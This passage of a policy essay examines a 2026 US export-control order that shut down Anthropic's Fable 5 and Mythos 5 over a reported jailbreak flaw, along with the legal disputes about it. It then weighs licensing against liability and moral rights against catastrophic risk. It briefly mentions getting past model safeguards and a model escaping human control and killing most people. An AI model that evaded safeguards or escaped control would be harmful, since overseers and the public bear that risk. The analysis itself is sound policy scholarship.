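Anthropic was testing its own defence, so this evidence would be weaker without outside review. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and appears to be the only outside expert to have read the report, concluded that its findings should never have led to an export control. The blogger thezvi quoted her in *The Once And Future Fable #3* and agreed with her about the flaw, but thought that Anthropic should have taken Fable down and that the White House deserves some deference when it declares an emergency. More than 80 security leaders called the shutdown reckless, arguing that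 similar abilities were already available elsewhere.

Both sides could be telling the truth about the refusal, because a company that thought a flaw trivial might well decline to withdraw a popular product over it. They disagree about how serious the flaw was. However, Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, says in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the two accounts cannot both be true.

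Later events offer some support for each side. In about two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. So the company could fix the problem, as officials had asked, although the fix also blocks more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That would weaken the government's case, since Kessler had cited the center as a source of the government's risk assessments, but only Anthropic's account of the researchers' view is public.

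The government has published no technical finding, so outsiders cannot settle the question. Even if no attack occurred between 12 and 30 June, that would not settle it, because the shutdown may have prevented one.

### Is using a model an "export"?

Lutnick's letter cited two legal provisions, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why both are a doubtful basis for the restrictions. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which allows an "is informed" letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. The law firm accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities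 give some basis for fearing this. But it knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever the country or purpose. Commerce could reply that Anthropic could not reliably tell a Canadian programmer from a Chinese spy posing as one.

To use either provision, Commerce must also show that it is controlling a "technology". The regulations define this as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not say which item. The model weights are the most natural candidate. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have controlled them, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. In any case, the weights stay on the company's servers, so an ordinary user never receives them.

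Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggested another route. Some of a model's answers might themselves count as technology, for instance if they contained the information needed to use controlled equipment for cyberattacks. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

Even if the models are technology, Commerce has to show that letting someone use them is an export. Sending an item abroad plainly is one, and the regulations also treat a company's release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The dispute is therefore largely about what counts as a "release", because a Fable user types a request and receives an answer without seeing the weights, the design or the code.

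Commerce's past positions weaken its case. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. When it revised the rules in 2016, it explained that potential access alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. This suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

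Commerce's best argument is probably distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of extracting its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can transfer the technology, giving someone access to a model starts to look like releasing the technology slowly. The Harvard essay responds that the deemed-export rule excludes finished software programs, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from them to the source code that programmers wrote.

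The order's legal basis was strongest for foreign employees who handled the weights directly. But Rozenshtein pointed out that barring them could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

He called the government's legal framework plausible but doubted that remote use counts as an export. He wrote on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter's text. Mayer Brown and the Harvard essay, which examined that text, were more sceptical of the order as a whole. Most of the published legal analysis therefore goes against Commerce on access, but Commerce has not published the full defence of its reading that it would have given in court.

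### The lawsuit and the end of the order

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June in federal court in Washington. Its product depended on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the judge to set the order aside.

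Legion argued that no statute gave Commerce this power. It relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize any executive power of great economic or political importance. That doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February decision striking down Trump's emergency tariffs. Legion also claimed that the models were "informational materials", which a related statute protects for reasons similar to those for protecting free speech.

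Anthropic did not join the suit. It had filed for a stock market listing, which open hostility with the administration could have hindered (Fortune, 2026). It was also already in court over the Pentagon's separate decision to designate it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. In August a federal judge in California found that this designation was retaliation for the company's public criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. In September a divided appeals court in Washington held that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Neither ruling concerned the Commerce order, so neither shows whether the same hostility influenced it.

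The order ended through negotiation. On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. On 30 June he withdrew all the controls, citing BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In return Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, and to cooperate with the government. The company announced it would give officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and supply computing power for government testing.

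Legion then dropped its claims, according to *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026), and no judge ruled on whether the order was lawful. The government can make such a lawsuit pointless by lifting the order before a court decides, so a court may never rule on an order that lasts only a few weeks.

### From voluntary review to "de facto" licensing

The agencies' deadline for the voluntary framework was 1 August. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, published in the online journal Lawfare, that the administration had still not published the framework by mid-October. It was unclear which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether a developer that took part could still share its models with foreign governments. Conner called it a "de facto" licensing system.

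The government's review is not strictly a licensing requirement, because no law forbids a company to release a model without one. But officials have given companies strong reasons to take part. On 26 June, the day of the partial clearance, another developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. In July, when a congressman asked how the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the path in the executive order. The more certain it is that refusing a review will lead to an order like Anthropic's, the more the review resembles a licensing requirement.

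On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed another voluntary agreement, covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

Three weeks later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, said that export controls were an appropriate way to keep uncooperative AI companies in line. He said Anthropic was under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back its model. Stan (2026) reports in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* that Michael cited past limits on encryption exports as a precedent and mentioned the Justice Department as another means of enforcement.

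The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that such threats make the voluntary agreements not fully voluntary. A company may sign mainly because it fears undisclosed penalties, and it has no threshold for judging whether it has complied. The institute goes too far when it says that a company cannot go to court, since Legion did sue. Its argument about incentives is stronger, because after June a developer deciding whether to sign had to consider what had happened to Anthropic.

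### An instrument made for another purpose

Export law sorts people by nationality, which has little to do with the danger officials described. Under the letter, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5, but Britain's own safety testers could not. The order worked as a general shutdown only because Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality. A company that could check would have been free to keep the model running for all citizens and permanent residents in the United States.

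The letter was also a very blunt response to the flaw Anthropic described. Rasser proposes a statute with graded responses, from a patch and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak to an emergency order for an acute threat. But export law only partly explains the bluntness. On 26 June Commerce used the same legal authority to exempt particular partners and employees, and it could have started with something similar.

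In its defence, the government had only poor alternatives on 12 June. Congress had given officials no emergency power over AI models, and the voluntary framework did not yet exist. Rasser says the June order showed the voluntary approach failing by its own standards. That may be too strong, because the agencies still had seven weeks to design the framework, and nobody can say how it would have handled Amazon's report. But Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and that did not prevent the clash.

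Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, as long as it acts under a statute with a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. The company objected to how officials had used the power and to their evidence.

The officials' motives are harder to judge from a single case. The order applied to a company that had been fighting the administration for months, and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. This is consistent with a reprisal, but also with Fable 5 being unusually dangerous or its maker unusually stubborn. These explanations will be easier to tell apart if Commerce ever sends such a letter to a developer on good terms with the White House.

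## Why require permission in advance instead of punishing or suing after harm?

A company may not sell a new drug or start up a nuclear power plant until the drug or the plant's design has passed strict safety tests. *Precautionary Constitutionalism*, by the legal scholar Vermeule, gives both rules as examples of precautionary principles, which in their strictest form reject a new technology until somebody shows that it is safe. Aircraft makers, surgeons and drivers need permission too. These rules sometimes stop people who would have harmed nobody, yet few people call them unjust.

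Schauer argued in "The Ubiquity of Prevention" that preventive justice cannot be a problem in itself, because societies already use it everywhere and could hardly function without it. But a common practice can still be harmful, and Walen objects that Schauer treats a person's future choice as one more fact to estimate, like whether someone committed a past crime. This is a serious objection to locking people up, but a much weaker one to licensing, because an examiner who refuses a licence usually isn't predicting what the applicant will choose to do.

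### What makes an ordinary licence acceptable

The philosopher LaFollette (1980), in *Licensing Parents*, argued that the state ought to require a licence for an activity if it could harm other people, if doing it safely takes a competence that not everyone has, and if officials have a moderately reliable way to test for that competence. He concluded that parents should need a licence. Many people reject that conclusion, but his criteria fit drivers, doctors and pharmacists well.

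LaFollette accepted that some good drivers freeze up and fail the driving test, and that some bad ones pass by luck. He thought licensing was justified despite these mistakes because bad drivers kill people and the restraint is fairly light. Someone refused a licence loses one opportunity, keeps every other liberty and can take the test again. But he also held that if the procedure is faulty enough, the state should stop licensing the activity until it has a better one.

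Frontier AI easily meets the first two conditions, since a model could hurt many people and building one safely takes skill. It is much less certain whether anyone has a moderately reliable test.

It also matters that refusing permission, like failing a learner driver, does not accuse anyone of wrongdoing. *Precogs* (2004), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, discusses a driver who lost his licence after telling his doctor that he drank more than six beers a day. A reader had compared this to *Minority Report*, a film in which police arrest people for murders they are predicted to commit. The post replies that nobody found the driver guilty or sent him to jail, and that it would be just as sensible to refuse a licence to someone who blacks out every day or two, though that person has done nothing wrong. It adds that the law must limit officials' discretion so that they cannot refuse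 people they dislike.

Ordinary licences also rest on general rules that everyone can read in advance. Schauer and Zeckhauser (2007) point out in *Regulation by generalization* that such rules always catch some harmless people. The law forbids driving through a red light even when the road is empty, and bars a sensible 15-year-old from voting. American courts have sometimes objected to such rules. New York once made it a crime to sell magazines without covers, because shops were returning the covers for a refund and selling the rest. In 1961 the state's highest court struck the law down because some sellers might be innocent. Schauer and Zeckhauser think the court was wrong, because a seller who knows the rule has fair warning, and innocent people are sometimes convicted on other kinds of proof too, such as eyewitness testimony.

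A compute threshold is a rule of this type, but Schauer and Zeckhauser's defence of such rules only partly covers it. They suppose, for the sake of argument, that 99 percent of coverless magazine sales are fraudulent, but nobody could claim that 99 percent of models trained with more than 10^26 operations are dangerous. The threshold therefore needs another defence, which may be that it only decides which companies officials examine, or that one missed danger could do enough harm to justify many needless checks. Schauer and Zeckhauser allow for the second defence, since they want lawmakers to weigh how often, and how badly, a rule errs in each direction.

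They also observe that people accept rules based on probability more readily when the regulated party is an institution. An institution usually has the same rule applied to it many times, so it gains from some errors and loses from others. This is true of a large AI company, but one mistaken refusal could put a start-up with a single model out of business.

Restraints aimed at particular people lack most of these features. *Pre-Crime Restraints* examines measures such as the employment restrictions that American states impose on sex offenders. Courts rarely find that these measures infringe core liberties, because nobody is locked up, so they carry very few procedural protections. Commerce's June letter to Anthropic, which named one company and gave no reason, was closer to these measures than to a driving licence, so the fairness of driving licences does not justify an order like it.

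### Shavell's comparison of lawsuits and safety rules

Even if licences can be fair, the state does not need them where ordinary law, applied after harm, would work as well. The legal economist Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations that should decide between liability and regulation in advance.

- **Knowledge.** If companies understand their risks better than officials do, liability works better, because a company that expects to pay for accidents will use what it knows to avoid them.
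- **Ability to pay.** If a company could cause more harm than it can pay for, the threat of a lawsuit is too weak.
- **Chance of being sued.** The threat is also too weak if victims may never sue, for instance because they cannot tell who harmed them.
- **Administrative cost.** Liability is usually cheaper to run, because courts act only when something has gone wrong.

Shavell (2012) later developed the last consideration. Under the negligence rule, which makes a careless party pay for the harm it causes, a court examines conduct only after an accident. If one firm in a hundred has an accident, the court examines only that firm, while an inspector might have to visit all hundred. The court can therefore study the firm in much more detail.

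Shavell concluded that the better system depends on the activity. In the working-paper version, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), he argued that liability should mainly control the activities that societies regulated little at the time, while the state should directly constrain the heavily regulated ones, especially those with serious hazards to health or the environment. A state can also use both, requiring a firm to meet a safety standard and still pay for any harm.

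### A worked example

Economists call an injurer "judgment proof" if it cannot pay in full what a court orders. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how this affects safety in accidents where the harm could exceed the injurer's assets.

Suppose a firm plans a project that might cause a $10 billion accident. Spending $20 million on extra safety work would cut the chance of the accident from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. The firm is strictly liable, meaning it must pay for any harm it causes even if it was careful. The table compares a firm that has $10 billion with one that has $1 billion.

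| | Without the safety work | With the safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm to be expected | $100 million | $10 million |
| Cost of the safety work | $0 | $20 million |
| Expected liability of the $10 billion firm | $100 million | $10 million |
| Expected liability of the $1 billion firm | $10 million | $1 million |

The richer firm does the safety work because spending $20 million cuts its expected liability by $90 million. The poorer firm's project is just as dangerous, but the firm can never lose more than its $1 billion. The same work would save it only $9 million, so it doesn't do it.

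The poorer firm may also go ahead with a project that it should drop. Suppose the project is worth $50 million, all of which goes to the firm. Without the safety work, the firm still expects to come out $40 million ahead, while society expects to lose $50 million. Shavell (2005) found more generally that people whose assets are smaller than the harm they could do take too little care and take up dangerous activities too often.

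One remedy is to require the firm to buy insurance for the full $10 billion. An insurer that could see the safety work would charge about $10 million if the firm did it and about $100 million if it did not, before adding its own costs. The poorer firm would then face roughly the same choice as the richer one. If the insurer could not see the work, it would have to charge the same either way, and the premium would give the firm no reason to do the work.

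*Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, compares firms that have too little money to pay for the harm they cause with firms that may escape being sued. A shortage of money caps a firm's liability, while a chance of escape reduces its expected liability in proportion to that chance. The $1 billion firm in the example would still pay in full for a $500 million accident. A firm that victims identified only one time in ten would expect to pay a tenth of the cost of any accident, large or small.

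### Applying the comparison to an AI catastrophe

The argument that developers may be unable to pay for the harm they cause is weaker for the largest AI companies. A company rich enough to have the FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties could probably pay for an accident that only just counted as catastrophic under the bill. A revenue threshold works against Shavell's reasoning, because lawsuits are least likely to deter the small firms that these bills mostly exempt. The exemptions may still be sensible, because they spare start-ups and researchers, and few small firms can afford to train a frontier model.

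His argument about escaping lawsuits applies even to rich companies. If an attacker used a model to help make a biological weapon, investigators might never learn which model it was, particularly if the attacker had downloaded the weights and run the model on their own computer. Even if investigators did identify it, the developer would argue that the attacker was responsible. Courts would have to decide how much the model had contributed, and the developer could not predict their ruling.

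If a model escaped human control and killed most people, there might be no one left to sue, no court to hear the case and no company to pay damages. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives a developer no reason to prevent that outcome, however rich the developer is, and the threat of prison fails for the same reason. The developer's staff would still have reason to be careful, because they would die too. But each of them risks only their own life, which is a small part of the total harm, and those who think the danger is remote will not be much deterred by it.

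This is probably the best argument for acting before harm, but it doesn't justify a licence by itself. Safety standards with inspections and fines also apply before harm, but they let a company act unless officials find a breach, whereas a licence makes it wait for an answer. The wait is most useful when a breach would be irreversible, as when a company publishes a model's weights. If a company keeps its weights private, officials who find poor security can order repairs, and in most cases that will be enough.

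### The case for waiting

Critics of new technology law say legislators have panicked many times before. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes a cycle of wonder, fear and legislation that runs from the printing press through magazines and elevators to ChatGPT. Members of the 2023–24 Congress proposed more than 150 bills about AI. Dickinson argues that most of the law needed already exists in the rules on injury, contract, property and crime, which cover everybody and which judges extend case by case. He accepts that some new laws are needed, but thinks they should be rare, modest and general.

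One advantage of judge-made law is that judges rule on harm that has already happened, while legislators have to guess what a technology will do. Judges also hear from two parties who each have a reason to expose the other's mistakes. When a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, a court can apply defamation law, compensate the victim and show other developers what to avoid. For most of the harm that AI does, this may well be better than requiring a licence.

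Waiting for lawsuits requires a first victim, though, and depends on the first case being small enough to learn from. Dickinson's history also relies on technologies that turned out fairly safe. Medicines, aircraft and reactors were once new too, and most countries decided not to wait for lawsuits over them. So the history doesn't show which group AI belongs to. Waiting is reasonable if serious AI accidents will start small and grow, because courts and insurers would have time to react, but unwise if the first serious accident might be very large.

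Strict liability with compulsory insurance is the most developed alternative to a licence. Insurers would put a price on risk, so officials would not have to judge each model. But insurers price risk best from past claims, and there are none from an AI catastrophe. No insurer could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, either. Insurance would therefore work well for ordinary and moderately large accidents, but not for the disasters that licensing is mainly meant to prevent.

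Private certification, as in the FRONTIER Act, replaces the official with a hired expert. Private verifiers can probably pay salaries that a government could not, and they can compete on skill. They may also compete on leniency, since the developer chooses the verifier and pays its fees. The bill requires verifiers to refer imminent catastrophic risks, which somewhat reduces the danger of leniency, but this duty doesn't apply when a verifier sees no such risk.

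A legislature can also regulate the company instead of the model. It could require good security, honest incident reports and protection for staff who raise concerns, without anyone having to approve a particular system. This is closer to how the law treats drivers, who take one test and do not need permission for each journey. Inspectors could draw on years of a company's conduct. However, a careful company can still build a model with an ability that nobody expected, and a rule about the company would not stop the model's release.

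### Could a regulator know enough to approve a model?

Pre-approval requires an official to judge whether a model is safe enough, and much of the case against it rests on the claim that no official can do this. Dickinson draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek to make this argument. Hayek held that the knowledge needed for good decisions is scattered among the people closest to each situation and never reaches central decision-makers. Dickinson adds that AI regulators have to settle on answers before the questions have stabilised. The rules are then hard to change, because American agencies must go through so many procedures to revise a rule that they often avoid doing it.

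Shavell's first consideration is whether companies or officials know more about the risk. Developers know their own models best, which also seems to favor liability, but they may not know whether a model can cause a disaster, because dangerous abilities can go unnoticed. On that question, the developer may be nearly as ignorant as the official. Officials also know some things that companies do not, such as which weapons hostile states are trying to build. The classified cyberattack test in the June 2026 executive order was meant to use this advantage.

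Licensing therefore depends heavily on LaFollette's third condition, a moderately reliable test. Where none exists, he suggested, officials could create one by testing a large group of prospective parents, following them for years to see who mistreated their children, and keeping the questions that had predicted it. He cited a questionnaire from Nashville General Hospital that classified a fifth of those interviewed as at risk. Within a year, serious breakdowns between parent and child were four to five times as common in that group as among the low-risk parents.

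Officials could check tests for some AI risks against real-world outcomes. For instance, they could score models on hacking tasks and then see which ones criminals use. They cannot do this for catastrophes, which would have to happen several times before anyone could tell whether a test predicted them. Officials would have to rely on tests of abilities that might lead to a catastrophe, and would learn little about how often a failed test means real danger. That is a strong reason for caution about refusing approval on a test result alone, but a weaker objection to requiring companies to have their models tested, since officials need the results to learn anything.

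Courts are not obviously better than regulators at judging whether a firm should have taken precautions. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer assume that both make mistakes, and find that regulation can sometimes improve on lawsuits. It may even be efficient for a regulator's approval to block lawsuits altogether when the activity benefits society by more than the harm expected from too few precautions, because fear of mistaken verdicts would otherwise discourage useful work. That condition could well hold for an AI model that helps people write letters or computer code, but it does not hold for a model whose worst failure would be enormous. A licence for a frontier model should therefore probably not protect its developer from being sued.

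### Regulatory capture and new competitors

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry comes to control the agency that is supposed to regulate it. Dickinson explains that a rule may be worth a great deal to a few large companies while costing each member of the public very little, so only the companies lobby. Agencies also depend on the industry for expertise. He expects large technology firms to shape the rules meant to restrain them.

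AI licensing looks especially vulnerable to capture. Few companies build frontier models, and most of the people who understand them work for those companies. A licensing office would deal with the same few applicants every year, and its staff might hope to work for them later. LaFollette answered the worry about biased examiners by saying that a rejected applicant could try again and would probably get a different one. That works for driving tests, which have thousands of examiners, but not for a single office where everyone knows every applicant.

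Licences can also keep competitors out. A company with thousands of employees can handle the paperwork and wait three months for an answer, but a new one may run out of money. Dickinson warns that premature rules also lock in early designs, which would favour the companies that made those designs. A high compute threshold protects newcomers for a while, but as computing gets cheaper, more firms will cross it. Unless the legislature raises the threshold, licensing will eventually cover companies it was never meant to include. Yearly adjustment, as in the Sanders and Casar bill, would reduce that danger.

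Regulatory capture is a reason to design a licence carefully, and sometimes to prefer another tool. But a lack of regulation also favours incumbents, who can release products without paying for the risks they impose on others. A captured regulator may be better than none if it keeps the worst models off the market, though it would give the public a false sense of safety.

### When developers ask for rules

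Some of the companies that would need a licence have asked for binding rules. Amodei did so in a June essay. In September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI also called for binding rules. Companies rarely ask the state to restrain them, and observers disagree about why these did.

One explanation for why AI developers ask for regulation is that they mean it. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to rivals that do not, but it would lose fewer if a rule slowed everybody. On this view, only a law can end the race between developers. Another explanation is regulatory capture, since an established company gains if a licence keeps newcomers out or if a single federal law replaces stricter state ones. A company can have both motives, and its request is equally consistent with each.

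The details of the regulation a company asks for are better evidence of its motives than the fact that it asks. A developer that supports outside inspection of its own unreleased models, or a rule that would delay its own next release, is asking for a burden on itself. Suspicion is reasonable if it mainly wants federal law to override state law, or approval that protects it from lawsuits. Anthropic's position has held up under some pressure, because it kept supporting a power to block unsafe models after the government had shut down two of Anthropic's models. But it also insisted on a statute and a fair process, which would have helped it in June.

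The requests do bear on Shavell's first consideration. If the people who know most about a technology say that the threat of lawsuits is not enough to keep it safe, that is some evidence they are right, even if they would profit from a rule. The evidence is not conclusive, because people who build a technology can exaggerate its power.

Companies that ask for licensing cannot consent to it on behalf of others. A company that wants to be restrained can restrain itself by contract or by submitting to an auditor. It needs a law only to restrain its rivals, who may not have agreed. Developers who publish their model weights have the most to object to. Rules written for companies that run models on their own servers may require continuous monitoring or a working off switch, which nobody can promise for downloaded copies. For developers who publish weights, such a licence could amount to a ban,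 requested by competitors who sell access to closed models. Supporters of licensing can answer that review before release is most useful for models that nobody can recall. That is a good argument for reviewing models dangerous enough to need it, but it doesn't justify requiring permission to publish weaker ones.

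## Do AI developers have a right to expose others to catastrophic risk?

A company cannot consent to licensing on behalf of its rivals, or to the risks of a dangerous model on behalf of the people that model might kill. An opinion article in Common Dreams argued for federal licensing in the autumn of 2026 and complained that the public "bears the catastrophic risk without ever having been asked".

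The objection about consent is that nobody has a right to gamble with other people's lives without their consent, even when the gamble is a good one on average. If people have a right against such gambles, a state that stops a developer is protecting them and takes away no liberty the developer was entitled to. This differs from Shavell's argument, which compared lawsuits and safety rules by their total cost to society.

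### A right against risk

Most people accept that they have a right not to be harmed. In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) described a man who comes home at nine every evening and flips on the hall light. One night, through coincidences nobody could have predicted, this sends a flash of electricity into the house next door and badly burns his neighbour. Thomson held that he infringed the neighbour's right although he was not at fault, because what he ought to do depends on what will in fact happen. In her earlier essay "Imposing Risks", she imagined accidentally causing a neighbour's death by turning on her stove, and said that she ought not to have caused the death but that turning on the stove was permissible.

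A right that depends on the outcome is of little use to regulators, because they have to decide before they know what the outcome will be. Under such a right, a developer who releases a new model infringes no one's rights if the model never hurts anyone, and thousands of people's rights if it kills thousands.

Some wrongs don't seem to depend on the outcome. Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, considers someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping man. The chamber is empty and the victim never finds out. He suffers no harm, but if he knew, he would surely say that the player violated his rights. A bystander could have used force to prevent the act, and the state could punish it.

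McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, explains such cases with his Risk Thesis, that people have a right that others not impose risks of harm on them. He measures a risk by multiplying the size of the harm by its probability, so a one in ten chance of a harm of size 10 counts the same as a one in a hundred chance of a harm of size 100. Whether an act is permissible depends on the risk at the time of acting, so a developer who recklessly releases a dangerous model and is lucky has acted just as impermissibly as one who is unlucky. A regulator can use such a right because it applies before anyone knows the outcome.

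In *Imposing Risk* (2017), the legal philosopher John Oberdiek offers another explanation of why risk can be wrong when no harm follows. He argues that a risk narrows people's options, even if they do not know about it, just as a hidden trap makes it unsafe to step in one place. Kenneth Simons, reviewing the book for the online legal journal Jotwell, doubts that this explains what is wrong with most risks. He imagines a surgeon who leaves a sponge inside a patient. The sponge could kill the patient at any time, whatever the patient does, so it makes no particular choice less safe. An AI system that might kill everyone is like the sponge, because nobody could avoid the danger by choosing differently. The simpler explanation, that such a system endangers people's lives, fits it better. Whether that danger is also a harm that criminal law may punish is a separate question.

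### Why a right against every risk forbids too much

Making toast carries a tiny risk of starting a fire that kills the neighbours. If people have an absolute right that others not expose them to any risk, nobody may make toast, drive a car or heat a house with coal. Holm calls this the Paralysis Problem in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*. A developer can argue that everyone else imposes risks without asking, so it is unfair to hold AI companies to a rule that nobody could live by.

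Requiring consent from everyone exposed to a risk does not solve the problem. Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that each person could then veto everyone else's driving, and the result would be "a society of stalemates".

An obvious remedy is to set a threshold, so that people have a right only against high risks. Nozick, the best-known philosophical defender of a minimal state, saw a problem with this for anyone who believes in strong rights. According to Hansson, he observed that the natural rights tradition treats the theft of even a penny as a violation. Since the tradition sets no minimum size for certain harms, it has no principled way to set a minimum probability for uncertain ones.

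McCarthy has a more practical objection. Suppose a man can dump a poisonous chemical in a pond, which gives one neighbour a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, or in a river, which gives each of a million people a one in a million chance. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, dumping it in the pond infringes a right and dumping it in the river infringes none. But the river is much worse, because if the risks are independent, there is about a 63 percent chance that somebody dies. Similarly, if a widely used AI model gave each of 8 billion people a one in a million chance of death, it could be expected to kill about 8,000, but with that threshold its developer would have infringed nobody's rights.

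### When the benefits are large enough

McCarthy accepts that people have a right not to have any risk imposed on them, but denies that this right is absolute. Someone whose life depends on a drug may take it from a neighbour who is away on holiday, although doing so infringes the neighbour's right and requires compensation. Similarly, a person may impose a risk if the good that results sufficiently outweighs the burden on those who bear it. Greater risks require more good to justify them. Small pleasures justify the risk of a Sunday drive, but only an emergency justifies speeding. Some risks, such as exposing a person to high levels of radiation, are so great that in normal circumstances no amount of good makes them permissible without consent.

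On McCarthy's account, a developer whose model creates a tiny risk and large benefits does not need anyone's permission. But a developer whose model creates a large risk cannot excuse itself by saying that it is impossible to ask 8 billion people, because McCarthy accepts that excuse only when the benefits already justify the risk.

His account of compensation is harder on developers. People who expose others to a risk usually owe compensation only if harm follows. McCarthy thinks this is fair because a guarantee of full compensation leaves the person at risk no worse off on average, even if nobody knows the probability of harm. But such a guarantee, like the threat of a lawsuit, is worthless if the harm is everyone's death, so compensation cannot make the risk that worries people most acceptable in the way it does ordinary risks.

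Smith objects that McCarthy makes rights too easy to override. If making toast infringes the neighbours' rights, then wanting toast is enough to override them. McCarthy also has trouble explaining why playing Russian roulette with one loaded gun among 100,000 is worse than making toast, when the risk could be equally small. McCarthy suggests that the roulette player intends the risk. Smith replies with a player who doesn't care about the risk and plays only because somebody has promised him a slice of toast, which seems hardly better.

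Smith's own solution is to add another sense of "risk". A death is a normal outcome of an action if it would need no special explanation. If the gun goes off, nothing needs explaining, since the bullet had to be somewhere. But if a toaster kills the man next door, people will ask about faulty wiring or a gas leak. Smith argues that people have a right against actions that could have their deaths as a normal outcome, however improbable the deaths are.

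This test shifts the disagreement about frontier AI to whether a catastrophe would require something unusual to go wrong. If a terrorist tricked a well-protected model into helping him build a weapon, someone would have to explain how he got past the safeguards, so the risk looks more like the toaster's. Loss of control is harder to classify. Some people think a very capable system whose goals nobody fully understands could turn against its makers without anything unusual going wrong, and for them, releasing it is like pulling the trigger. Others would regard such an event as a bizarre malfunction.

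Hansson asks who benefits from a risk rather than how large the benefit is. He thinks everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that other considerations can override this right, and he looks for a rule to decide when they do. Requiring only that benefits outweigh risks would let a factory poison its neighbours for the profit of people far away, while requiring each risk to benefit the person exposed to it would stop nearly all technology. His rule allows exposing someone to a risk only if the risk is part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to that person's advantage. The system must be equitable because it could otherwise leave dangerous work to one class and make that class only slightly better off than it would be with no society at all.

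A frontier developer could meet this standard for modest risks if its products were widely available, since most people would gain something, but meeting it for a serious risk of catastrophe would be much harder. The danger falls on everyone, including people with no internet connection, while a large part of the profit goes to a few thousand shareholders and employees. A developer might answer that the system as a whole, with its medicines and power stations, still benefits everyone. But then any single reckless project could be justified by the good that the others do, so Hansson's rule works only if each large risk has to improve the system it belongs to.

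According to Simons, Oberdiek tests whether a risk is permissible by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that allows all activities with the same risks and benefits. Oberdiek uses this test to answer the charge that his view forbids too much. Even Amish farmers, who refuse modern transport, gain from a general permission to do things about as risky and useful as driving. But nobody gains from a general permission to impose a 1 percent risk each year of killing everyone. If ten projects used that permission at once, humanity would have almost a 10 percent chance of dying out within the year.

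### A 1 percent chance of killing everyone

No one knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, so the 1 percent used here is hypothetical, but it can be compared with the risks that a safety regulator tolerates. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive in 2001, puts the limit at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year for a member of the public on whom others impose a risk "in the wider interest of society".

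If an AI project has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in a given year, each person has a 1 in 100 chance of dying from it that year. That is 100 times HSE's limit and more than a typical person's chance of dying from all other causes together, since a little under 1 percent of the world's population dies each year.

This comparison does not depend on the total number of deaths. A project with a 1 percent yearly chance of killing all 100 people in a village would exceed the limit by the same factor. The case against the project therefore rests on a complaint that each person can make alone, not on adding many small claims into a large one.

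Hansson gives a reason to care about the risk to each individual. He imagines a gas leak in a factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who would have a 90 percent chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Releasing the gas would kill ten people on average, so anyone who counts only expected deaths would send in the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational manager may refuse to send him in, because it would be unfair to the repairman.

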